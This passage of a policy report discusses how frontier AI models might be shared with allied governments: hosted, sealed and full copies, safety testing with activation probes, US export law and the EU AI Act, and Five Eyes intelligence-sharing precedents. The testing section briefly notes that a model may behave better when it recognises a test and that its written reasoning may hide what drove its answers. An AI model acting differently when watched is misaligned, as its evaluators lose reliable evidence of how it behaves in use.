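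Moving the machines to the ally's soil improves some of this. Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) consists of servers and software that Google supplies for a customer's own site. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025), who runs the product for Google, describes a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks. Both can run Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. With the connected version, the data can stay in the country and the ally can guard the building. Queries from local offices don't have to cross an undersea cable, so the service could continue if a cable were cut, though the machines may rely on an outside connection for maintenance or permission to run.

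A local data centre protects secrecy much less if a foreign company still administers the machines. The company's engineers may be able to read queries from abroad, and US authorities may still be able to obtain the data under the CLOUD Act, which applies to data a provider controls, wherever it is stored. A government that wants a local data centre for privacy should therefore first ask who has administrator rights, and from where.

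### Gemini behind an air gap

Air-gapped GDC is the closest product on the market to a sealed copy of a frontier model. According to Shirodkar, it is authorised for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels, and Gemini runs on it using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shirodkar quotes Nvidia's Justin Boitano, who credits the chips' "confidential computing", a protected-memory technique that can keep administrators from reading what the machine is processing. It can also help protect the weights from the customer.

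Singapore, a close security partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, is an early customer for the platform. Its Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) develops technology for the police and other public safety services. In Google's 2025 announcement, HTX's chief AI officer, Chee Wee Ang, said the agency would use GDC, Google's Vertex AI development platform and its Agentspace search tool, but did not mention Gemini. Vertex AI on GDC also runs open-source and third-party models, so HTX could use GDC without having a copy of Gemini.

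Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed in April 2026, offer Gemini only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer gets a service, not a licence to the model. It may use Gemini only through Google's programming interface and may not download any part of the model. The weights are in the customer's building, but legally the arrangement is still hosted access.

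This may be the most important clause in the document for a government that wants only its own staff to run its secret systems. Google offers a version of air-gapped GDC that customers operate themselves, but under these standard terms that version does not include Gemini. The government would have to negotiate an exception or give security clearance to Google's operators, who might be local citizens. It would also have to find out what those operators can see. Google promises not to train models on the customer's data without permission, but that promise does not by itself prevent an administrator from looking at it.

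The customer is responsible for protecting the models. It must limit access to designated people, keep access logs, restrict external storage devices and lock the rooms that hold the hardware. It must also track the custody of any storage that contains a model, and report a breach promptly. If it fails to do so, Google may immediately suspend its use of any or all Google models. Enforcing a suspension across an air gap presumably depends on Google's operators or on some control built into the machines. When the contract ends, the customer must stop using the models and delete them.

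Responsibility for installing updates depends on who runs the system. A customer that operates GDC itself must install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice, a demanding schedule for a government that tests every change before allowing it onto a secret network. With Gemini, Google's operators install the updates. In its launch announcement, Google promised its "most capable models" without naming versions. A buyer that needs a particular level of ability should have the contract specify the version and the longest acceptable delay before the next one.

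The terms do allow some retraining. Where a Google service supports fine-tuning, only the customer can access the resulting model, though Google owns the intellectual property in it. Google may not use that model, even after the contract ends. Shirodkar, however, promotes a different method for adapting Gemini, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the customer's documents and adds relevant passages to each question without changing the weights. This is often enough for a ministry that wants answers based on its own files, and an official can correct a document without retraining anything. It is less useful to a military unit that wants the model to learn a new skill.

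A government buyer also may not use Gemini's answers to build a similar model, which rules out distillation, or to replace a Google model indirectly. A ministry that used Gemini for a few years while training a national substitute on its answers would break the contract. Customers may not use the generative services for clinical purposes or in a service aimed at people under 18, so health and education ministries would need different terms for some of their most obvious uses. Google can also update its prohibited-use policy during the contract.

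### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The best-documented delivery of a closed frontier model to a classified government network took place inside the United States, and no foreign government received the model. In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived with armed guards at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, carrying the weights of the reasoning model o3 in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer that had moved to a classified network. Los Alamos shares the machine with researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

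Delivery to an ally would be much the same. People would carry encrypted disks into a guarded building and load them onto a machine with no outside connection. The developer's continuing involvement would be harder to reproduce. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers who hold US security clearances. An ally would have to grant the developer's foreign employees clearance to discuss its secrets, or do without much of that advice.

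It is unclear from the public accounts whether the laboratory has a sealed copy or a full one, because neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos says who holds the keys, whether laboratory staff can read the weight files, or whether they may retrain the model. The case is good evidence that a developer will deliver a frontier model to a network it cannot reach from outside, at least for its own government, but not that it would let the recipient open the files.

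Los Alamos also found that putting a machine on a secret network makes it unavailable to anyone outside that network. Venado at first served a wide range of science, but its move to the classified network cut off a number of research projects. Vox gives this as a major reason for two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified work. An ally with several levels of secrecy might likewise need a separate installation for each, and the number of copies would grow faster than the number of agencies using them.

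Demand was high from the start. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." After a year of the partnership, the laboratory reported increased use of the models on Venado. The operator of an isolated system cannot rent more capacity when demand rises, and a model stays the same until somebody carries in a new one. By December 2026, o3 was far behind the frontier. An ally planning a similar installation should budget from the start for repeated deliveries and for people to test each new version before staff rely on it.

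### What a full copy adds

No American developer is publicly known to have given an allied government a full copy of a closed frontier model. The existing examples of governments using a full copy involve open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, which Singapore's national AI programme builds on.

A government that holds a full copy must do work that a host would otherwise do. It needs software that turns text into the numbers the model processes, divides the calculations among many chips and manages requests from thousands of users. If the model acts as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools, it needs further software to run commands, store notes and check results. Two governments with identical weights could get different results if one has better software. A full-copy agreement should therefore list the supporting programs, the separate safety filters and the developer's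 test results. Otherwise, the ally may receive a model that performs worse than the one it tried as a hosted customer.

In return, the ally gets more privacy and freedom than any other form of access offers. It can work on secret material without arranging security clearances for the supplier's staff, and it can change the model in ways that neither side planned when signing the contract.

The value of the extra freedom depends on how good the ally's engineers are. A government that has never fine-tuned a large open-weight model is unlikely to do better with a closed one, and it can practise on the open-weight model first without permission. If search over its own documents gives good answers, it may not need to change the weights at all.

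### What testers can do without the weights

Safety testers can do much of their work through queries alone, without the weights. They can ask dangerous questions, try thousands of jailbreaks or put the model on a simulated network and see whether it breaks in. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that Claude Mythos was the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack in full. Such a test requires a model that can issue commands and receive the results, and the model can run on the developer's machines.

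Testers need more than a normal customer account. Safety filters can hide what a model can do, so testers want a version without them as well as the public version. They also need the developer to keep the model fixed during the test, allow a very large number of queries and show any written reasoning in full. Standard contract terms can also restrict testing. Under the air-gapped GDC terms, a customer may not use prompts to discover training data, although a tester might want to do this to see whether a model has memorised something dangerous. A customer may publish benchmark results only with enough information to replicate them, which would be awkward when the test contains secrets.

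Testers need the model's internal states to answer some questions. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Testers can train a small detector, or probe, on them. If h is the list of activations, a simple probe calculates p = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the examples are honest and dishonest answers, p may estimate how likely a new answer is to be dishonest. Testers can also add a chosen direction v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they raise α.

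These methods can help when a model's outputs are poor evidence. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, and its written reasoning may leave out what drove the answer. Probes also make mistakes, especially on material unlike their training examples, so a tester would not want to rely on them alone. However, an ally that can only send queries cannot use any of these methods.

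Testers can study a model's internal states without holding its weights. The developer can run a tester's probe on its own machines and return the scores. It can let testers fine-tune a copy through a controlled service to learn what a thief could make the model do. It can also admit them to a secure room for a few weeks. The developer may limit how many activations it releases, since enough of them could help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model.

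Two weaknesses remain when the developer hosts the test. The developer can see the tests and may later train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. To address this, the two sides could put a sealed copy in the tester's building for the length of the test, with an interface that exposes activations. A sealed copy that only answers questions would be no better for this work than hosted access. The tester also has to trust that the hosted model is the one the public will get. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights can help with this if the developer also lets somebody check the fingerprint of the released model.

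### Matching the form to the purpose

For flaws in widely used software, outputs are normally enough if they arrive early and with evidence. Hosted access is worthwhile when the ally wants to examine its own code and would accept the host seeing it. An ally would probably accept that for the code of an ordinary public website, but not for code that runs a weapons system.

Hosted access doesn't work for classified queries that the host must not see. A data centre on the ally's soil doesn't solve this if foreign administrators can read the traffic. A sealed copy can work, but only if the seal keeps the ally from accessing the weights and the supplier's operators from seeing the queries. The cheaper alternative is to run an older, open-weight model on the ally's own isolated network. Many agencies could start with that and ask for a sealed frontier model only for tasks the open-weight model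 does badly.

Work without a connection also calls for a copy on site. A submarine or a remote base may be offline for weeks, and a government bunker has to function when an enemy has cut the cables, so hosted access is useless in these places. A sealed copy is suitable if it can run for the whole period without renewing a licence. The ally should test this by disconnecting the system for longer than it expects to be offline. A ship has limited power and space for chips, so a smaller model that fits on board may be more useful than a frontier model that does not.

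Most public services can use hosted access with a second model as backup. A full copy would give a tax office more independence than it needs and require it to maintain the software and guard the weights. The case for a full copy is strongest where an ally must extensively retrain a model on material it cannot share, for work that outsiders must not be able to interrupt. Some military and intelligence work meets these conditions, but a ministry that requests a full copy for such work should be able to specify the retraining it plans and explain why a sealed copy with a fine-tuning service would not be enough.

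## Export law and the permission to share

The developer has to find out whether it needs a licence, whichever form of access the two sides choose. In the United States the main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. As of December 2026, no entry on the regulations' control list names model weights, and items outside the list need no licence for most destinations, so a developer could probably send a closed model to an allied government without one. It would still be rash to do so without asking the department first, because in June it used a single letter to take two models offline worldwide.

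### Exports, re-exports and deemed exports

Sending an item out of the United States, whether by aeroplane or over a network, is an export. Sending an American item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which may also need an American licence. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export. The regulations count it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The same release abroad, to a national of a third country, is a deemed re-export.

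If an American developer sends a full copy of the weights to a British agency in London, that is an export. If the agency forwards the weights to Australia, that is a re-export, and if it lets a Polish engineer on its staff open the files, that is probably a deemed re-export to Poland. If the agency gives the copy to a British defence contractor, that is a transfer within the country, which can also need a licence. The developer may also be making a deemed export at home if a French researcher works directly with the weights in San Francisco.

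All of this assumes that weights are "technology" in the legal sense. They probably are, according to the Harvard Law Review, which quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calling them "the actual technology item itself". But a court could instead class them with object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the deemed-export rule excludes. Weights do resemble object code, since they are trillions of numbers that no human can read. In that case, sending weights abroad would still be an export, but letting a foreign employee handle them in California would not.

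The hardware in a sealed machine is subject to separate export rules from the weights. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to many countries. On 19 November 2026 BIS added Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American company that runs a sealed model in Singapore may therefore be able to receive servers without a licence, even though selling the same servers to a Singaporean agency would require one. This depends on whether the company or the agency counts as the end user.

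Under the regulations, sending unclassified technology or software abroad is generally not an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient by approved methods. But giving someone the key, knowing that this will release the contents, requires the same permission as sending the contents. An encrypted disk of weights may therefore be able to leave the country without permission, and the legal question may arise only when the key reaches the machine. BIS wrote these provisions for files that people open, and it is unclear how they apply to a machine that decrypts the weights to run the model but prevents its owner from accessing them. A careful developer would settle this with BIS before shipping the disk.

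Hosted access has long been the easiest case. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarises the bureau's historical position that a company exports nothing when foreigners remotely use software it runs on an American server, as long as they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that view, an ally's officials could query a model hosted in Virginia without an export licence. This position no longer applies if the machines are moved to the ally's soil, because the weights then leave the United States, even if the developer's own staff keep sole control of them.

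Sharing only a model's outputs can still raise an export question. Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model might be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop another item on the control list. American rules cover some technology for building "intrusion software", but they exempt the disclosure of vulnerabilities to people who will fix them. Sharing a list of flaws for an ally's engineers to fix is therefore fairly unlikely to break these rules, but sharing a finished attack tool might.

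### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first American attempt at a general export rule for weights. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It created a new control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and exempted published weights. Sending controlled weights anywhere in the world would have required a licence, and BIS would have reviewed every application with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

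Under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, exporters did not have to apply for an individual licence to send controlled weights to organisations headquartered in 18 partner countries, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Companies from the listed countries could also get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Some NATO members, such as Poland and Estonia, were not on the list.

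The rule also covered some models that no American had helped to train. King & Spalding explain that it applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology. A company that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips could have needed American permission to send it to Brazil. A future rule could revive the provision, so it matters to any ally that plans a national model as a fallback.

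The threshold of 10^26 operations looks much less useful now than it did in 2025. A common estimate of training operations is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion weights per token and trains on 80 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Diffusion Rule would have let the company send the weights of those models almost anywhere without a licence under 4E091.

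A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given ability, models with that ability can fall below a threshold they would have exceeded a year earlier. A threshold based on tested abilities, such as success in simulated cyberattacks, would track the danger more closely. But a developer can calculate operations before training starts, whereas it can learn a model's abilities only through testing, and testers may disagree about the results. A workable rule would probably use a compute figure to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which weights need a licence.

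The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never applied the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed 4E091 from the control list. Close allies no longer face a worldwide licence requirement for weights, but they also no longer have a written exception to cite if Washington decides to restrict a model.

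### The letter of 12 June

Without a general rule, Commerce acted against Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, often before issuing a public rule. The June letter was far broader, covering every foreign person in the world. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. In the letter, Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald.

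Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22 of the regulations. The Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by notice to an individual exporter, which fits the June letter well. But it concerns technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls on Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none. An opponent could use that answer in court.

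Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that this worry had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But the firm knows of no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. A requirement that broad covers users with little connection to military intelligence, such as a Danish water company that wants to check its own software.

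Both claims also require an export, and the letter treated remote use of a model as one. BIS had previously taken the opposite position. It advised in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity falls outside the regulations, issued an opinion on cloud companies' foreign employees in 2011, and reaffirmed the 2009 advice in 2014. All three were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote in June. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

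The export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Commerce could add that distillation lets a foreign laboratory extract a model's abilities through queries alone, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also recover source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. That answer is convincing for ordinary users, but less so for an organisation that sends millions of queries to train a rival model. An order aimed at bulk extraction would have been easier to defend than one that covered every Canadian with a subscription.

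Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exception for published software, since Fable 5 was open to the public. This argument is weaker and conflicts with the previous one, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has hardly published it.

### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress could give BIS the power it claimed. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). There is no record of a Senate vote, and the House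 bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that lawmakers think BIS lacks the power today. The inference is reasonable because three advisory opinions also support it, though legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has.

BIS chose a more cautious method for its November rule on remote access. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement applies to the chips, which cross a border, rather than to remote use itself. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position. An allied data centre that rents capacity to Chinese companies should check whether it exceeds the limit of 12 million on the bureau's measure of processing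 performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The courts have not settled the matter either. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a federal judge to vacate the order, The Next Web reported. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and that the model's answers were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects. The 2018 Act shields export decisions from the usual grounds for challenging an agency, so a company has to show that Commerce had no power to decide as it did, not just that it decided badly.

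Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. No court is publicly known to have ruled on the case, and the government can argue that the withdrawal left nothing to decide. Legion could reply that Commerce remains free to send another letter. Whatever the ruling, an allied government should assume that hosted access can stop in an afternoon, because a court is unlikely to act fast enough to prevent it.

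### The executive order of 2 June

The voluntary pre-release review under the June executive order does not produce an export licence or protect a developer from a later letter from Commerce. US government testers had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Commerce still stopped the model three days after it came out. A developer can legally decline the review, but Commerce may still send it a letter.

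For allies, the order mainly affects timing. Because American agencies get access first, a participating developer cannot safely promise an ally access on the same day. A contract could instead promise the model within a fixed number of days after the American review ends. Since the government has not published how long a review takes, the ally would also want a final date, after which it could cancel or claim compensation. Mayer Brown quotes one developer, which limited its June launch at the government's request, as hoping for "a repeatable process for future model releases". A published timetable would let allies write these delivery clauses with more confidence.

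### The ally's own law

An ally may also have legal powers over the developer. The European Commission has the strongest, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it may evaluate a model when it cannot tell from the developer's documents whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

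The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. This presumption probably applies to many of the Claude models that the American rule would not have covered.

However, Article 92 gives the Commission a right to examine a model, not to use it. ENISA could not rely on it to search European networks for flaws, and no ministry could use it to obtain a copy for classified work. The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also depends on the developer placing the model on the EU market, and largely exempts research and testing before then. If a developer keeps its newest model out of Europe, by choice or at the US government's request, the Commission can demand little.

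American and European law could also conflict. If Commerce required a licence for all foreign access to a model already on sale in Europe, and the Commission then demanded access under Article 92, the developer would have to obtain the licence or break one of the two laws. It might withdraw the model from Europe instead. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance that Commerce will license access for official evaluation, which is a much smaller concession than a general right to use the model.

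Britain has no comparable power, since its testers work by voluntary agreement. But the domestic laws of any ally that holds a copy might force it to disclose or move the weights. A court might order the ally to produce them as evidence, or a parliamentary committee might ask to inspect them. If the ally retrains the model, its own export controls could apply when it sends the new version back to the American developer. The ally's lawyers should identify these laws before the weights arrive, while the supplier can still choose a different form of access.

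### What a licence application must answer

BIS has published no form or checklist for an allied government's copy of a frontier model. Its concerns in other cases suggest that an application, or a request for written confirmation that no licence is necessary, should cover the following:

- **The item.** Which version of the model is it, and does the permission extend to updates, to versions that the ally fine-tunes and to smaller models that it distils?
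- **The people.** Which agency receives the model, which companies operate and repair the machines, and what nationalities do the people with administrator rights hold?
- **The places.** Where are the machines and the backups? A naval vessel that carries a copy into another country's port may be re-exporting it.
- **The use.** What will the ally do with the model, and which uses, such as offensive hacking, does the agreement rule out?
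- **Onward sharing.** May the ally pass the weights to a contractor or another government, and do the same limits apply to the model's findings?
- **Protection.** Who holds the keys, what prevents theft, and how soon must the ally report a breach?
- **The end.** What must the ally delete or return when the permission expires, and who checks?

The June episode produced a simpler approach to hosted access. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). According to Mayer Brown, the exemption covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Commerce could name an allied agency in the same way and clear its whole staff, so the developer would not have to check each user's nationality. Commerce could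 also put the technical features that concern it into a public control, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that developers and allies would know in advance which models need a licence.

Any such permission is easy to withdraw. A standard export licence usually lasts four years, but BIS may revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. An exemption letter gives even less assurance, because the official who signed it can replace it with another letter.

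If Washington withdraws permission, hosted access ends as soon as the developer complies. With a sealed copy, the developer would have to stop sending updates and new keys. Revoking the licence for a full copy would make further transfers unlawful and end the developer's help, but the ally could still run the model. Washington would then have to rely on pressure, such as refusing to share the next model or restricting chip exports.

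An ally can ask for better terms, such as a notice period, written reasons and time to move essential services to another model. It can accept an immediate cut-off for safety reasons but insist on notice before one made for political reasons. The developer cannot grant these protections alone, because its contract does not bind the Commerce Department. The US government would have to commit to them in an agreement with the allied government.

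## Rules for passing on secrets, from intelligence sharing

Governments already have roughly the kind of agreement such a commitment would need. Since the Second World War, the United States and its partners have exchanged intercepted messages, codebreaking methods and sometimes equipment, under written rules about who may see the material and what each side may withhold. Several of the older agreements are now public. These agreements would not automatically cover a frontier model, because they apply to information a government has classified, and a closed model's weights are a company's commercial property. But a negotiator could copy some of their clauses almost word for word.

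### What the UKUSA partners shared and withheld

In March 1946 Britain and the United States signed what became known as the UKUSA agreement on communications intelligence, which comes from intercepting and studying other countries' messages. According to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. These five countries are the "Five Eyes".

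Sir Edward Travis, who led the British codebreakers, came to Washington with authority to arrange complete collaboration, and argued that any exception could only lead to suspicion. The US Navy wanted to keep some methods to itself. According to the minutes of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945) for 1 November, the two sides settled on one rule for products, such as intercepted traffic and decoded messages, and a looser one for methods.

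Under the draft in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), each side would share all its products unless it asked for an exception and the other agreed. An American general suggested that notifying the other side should be enough, but those at the meeting kept the requirement for agreement because it would push the partners to settle their differences. Either party could withhold a method without the other's agreement when its "special interests" required, but it had to notify the other and describe what it was withholding well enough to convey its significance. The revision of October 1956, in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), kept both rules.

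A model-sharing agreement could use the same division. The ally would receive findings that affect its security, such as flaws in software it uses, unless it agreed to wait. The supplier could withhold the weights, or an entire new model, but would have to tell the ally and describe roughly what the model can do. Under such a clause, the British government would have received formal notice in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was staying in American possession. Under UKUSA, the withholding party decides how much to describe, so an ally should ask for something more definite, such as the model's scores on tests both governments use.

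A 1950 policy statement on military information, published by the State Department, was more restrictive. It promised a "full and frank interchange" but let either government exclude any newly developed field by notifying the other. The US government would probably prefer this rule for AI, where almost everything is newly developed. An ally that accepted it would have little assurance of getting the next model.

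The appendices in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) explain how the partners divided their work. Each chose codebreaking tasks that suited its needs, then told the other what those tasks were and roughly how many people were working on them. They then dropped duplicate tasks by agreement. Governments could organise defensive work with AI in the same way. The Glasswing partners found flaws faster than engineers could check and patch them, so two governments that scan the same software with the same model are wasting effort. One could scan operating systems and the other industrial controllers, and they could exchange confirmed findings.

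### Reports, raw data and equipment

An intelligence partner can share a finished report, the raw data behind it or the means of collecting more. A finished report is like outputs-only sharing, since the recipient gets a conclusion and has to trust whoever reached it. Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 in much the same way.

The 1946 partners went further and routinely sent each other copies of all the raw traffic they collected, though neither had to reveal how it had obtained the messages. With raw traffic, a partner can ask its own questions and catch the other's mistakes. Hosted access to a model also lets an ally ask its own questions, but the company hosting the model can usually see the queries and can end the service. British analysts could study American intercepts without the Americans watching, and would still have had them if relations had soured.

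Weights are most like the tools used to collect intelligence. The 1946 terms let one partner give, lend, sell or rent codebreaking devices to the other. Later, foreign governments paid the NSA tens of millions of dollars a year for interception equipment, according to The Intercept's *How the ‘Accommodation Buy’ Process Came To Be* (2018). The practice began in the late 1980s, when partners had fallen behind technically and needed the NSA's help to modernise. The NSA also helped them install and use the equipment.

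This is a precedent for giving an ally powerful equipment along with people who know how to run it. But a satellite dish collects only certain signals and can't be duplicated by copying a file, so a government willing to sell an ally a listening station could still reasonably refuse to hand over weights.

### Originator control and releasability

Under originator control, a recipient may not pass material on without the supplier's consent. Between governments, this is often called the third-party rule. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes a 1961 security agreement between Britain and the United States. The recipient agrees not to release information to a third government without approval, to protect it about as well as the sender does, and to use it only for the purpose given. The recipient also agrees to respect private rights such as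 patents and trade secrets, a promise that a developer would want for its weights.

American agencies apply a similar rule to one another. ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, sets it out in *Application of Dissemination Controls*. Recipients of material marked ORCON ("originator control") need the originator's permission before they send it beyond the authorised group or take investigative, operational or legal action based on it. The limits on distribution also cover any analysis that includes even part of the material. An agreement to share model weights needs an equivalent rule for derivatives. Otherwise an ally could keep its promise not to pass on the weights and still give a third country a fine-tuned version of the model or a student model distilled from it.

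Strict originator control over every output, however, would defeat the purpose of defensive sharing. Suppose a British agency uses an American model to find a flaw in German industrial software. Only the German manufacturer, a third party, can repair it. While the agency waits for American permission to tell the manufacturer, the flaw remains open everywhere the software runs, including in the United States.

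The ODNI guidance suggests some remedies. Originators should approve further recipients in advance where they can. Otherwise they have three days to review a request, with an extension that should generally not exceed seven days, and must answer urgent requests within 24 hours. They must justify a refusal in writing, and the requesting agency can ultimately appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. Originators also separate the substance of a report from its source, for example with a "tearline" that marks off a version safe for wider distribution. In the German case, the manufacturer could be told about the flaw and given the evidence without learning which model found it. It would be simplest for the agreement to pre-approve disclosure to whoever maintains the affected software. For other disputes, the two governments would need a joint committee because an ally, unlike an American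 agency, cannot appeal to the Director.

Releasability markings show who may receive material. NOFORN means that no foreign government or foreign national may receive it without further approval. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, permits release to those countries. Similar labels could go on test results, query logs and each fine-tuned version of a model, which might all have different permitted recipients. Labels work only if people and computer systems check them, and a label on a weight file does not prevent copying.

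The third-party rule can also keep a country's own oversight bodies from examining shared material. Privacy International notes that governments have treated these bodies as third parties, so a foreign agency must consent first. It suggests explicitly exempting them from the rule. An ally that wants its parliamentary committee or safety testers to examine a shared model should have them named as permitted recipients before it signs the sharing agreement.

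### Clearances and inspections

Under the 1946 rules, people who worked on communications intelligence and most of those who received it had to pass special security enquiries. Each government kept a complete list of the people it had cleared and told the other roughly how many were in each department. Neither could give the material to anyone likely to exploit it for commercial gain. This ban would matter more for weights than it did for intercepts, because several allies are sponsoring national AI companies that could learn a great deal from an American model.

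Current American agreements extend these duties to buildings and contractors. The *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement* from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales, requires the recipient to check that each facility can protect the material, appoint someone responsible for it there and inspect the site periodically. The recipient must report even a potential loss, and needs written consent to share the material with any firm owned or controlled by citizens or companies of a third country, which could rule out some data-centre operators.

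The United States also inspects its partners. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook for officials who handle arms sales, describes visits by American teams that assess whether a government is able and intends to protect classified military information. The teams examine how it vets staff and handles information, as well as its industrial security and its buildings. The United States has reciprocal general security agreements with about 72 countries, so these partners may also send teams to inspect American security.

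The standard visit clause would be weak protection for weights. In the DSCA text, each side accepts visits "when mutually convenient", which gives a careless custodian time to correct lapses before inspectors arrive. An agreement on weights should allow inspections at short notice. The text does provide well for the end of a relationship. The security agreement remains in force for as long as the recipient holds any of the classified material, so an ally would still have to guard its copy of the weights after a political cut-off.

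DSCU lists five conditions that American officials must also satisfy before a release. The release has to fit US foreign and security policy. If the information were compromised, the risk to the American military position must not be unreasonable. The recipient must give the information substantially the same protection, and the United States must gain at least as much as the information is worth. Officials may release only what the purpose requires. This last condition favours the least access that serves the purpose, and the second would be hard to meet for the weights of a new model with strong hacking abilities.

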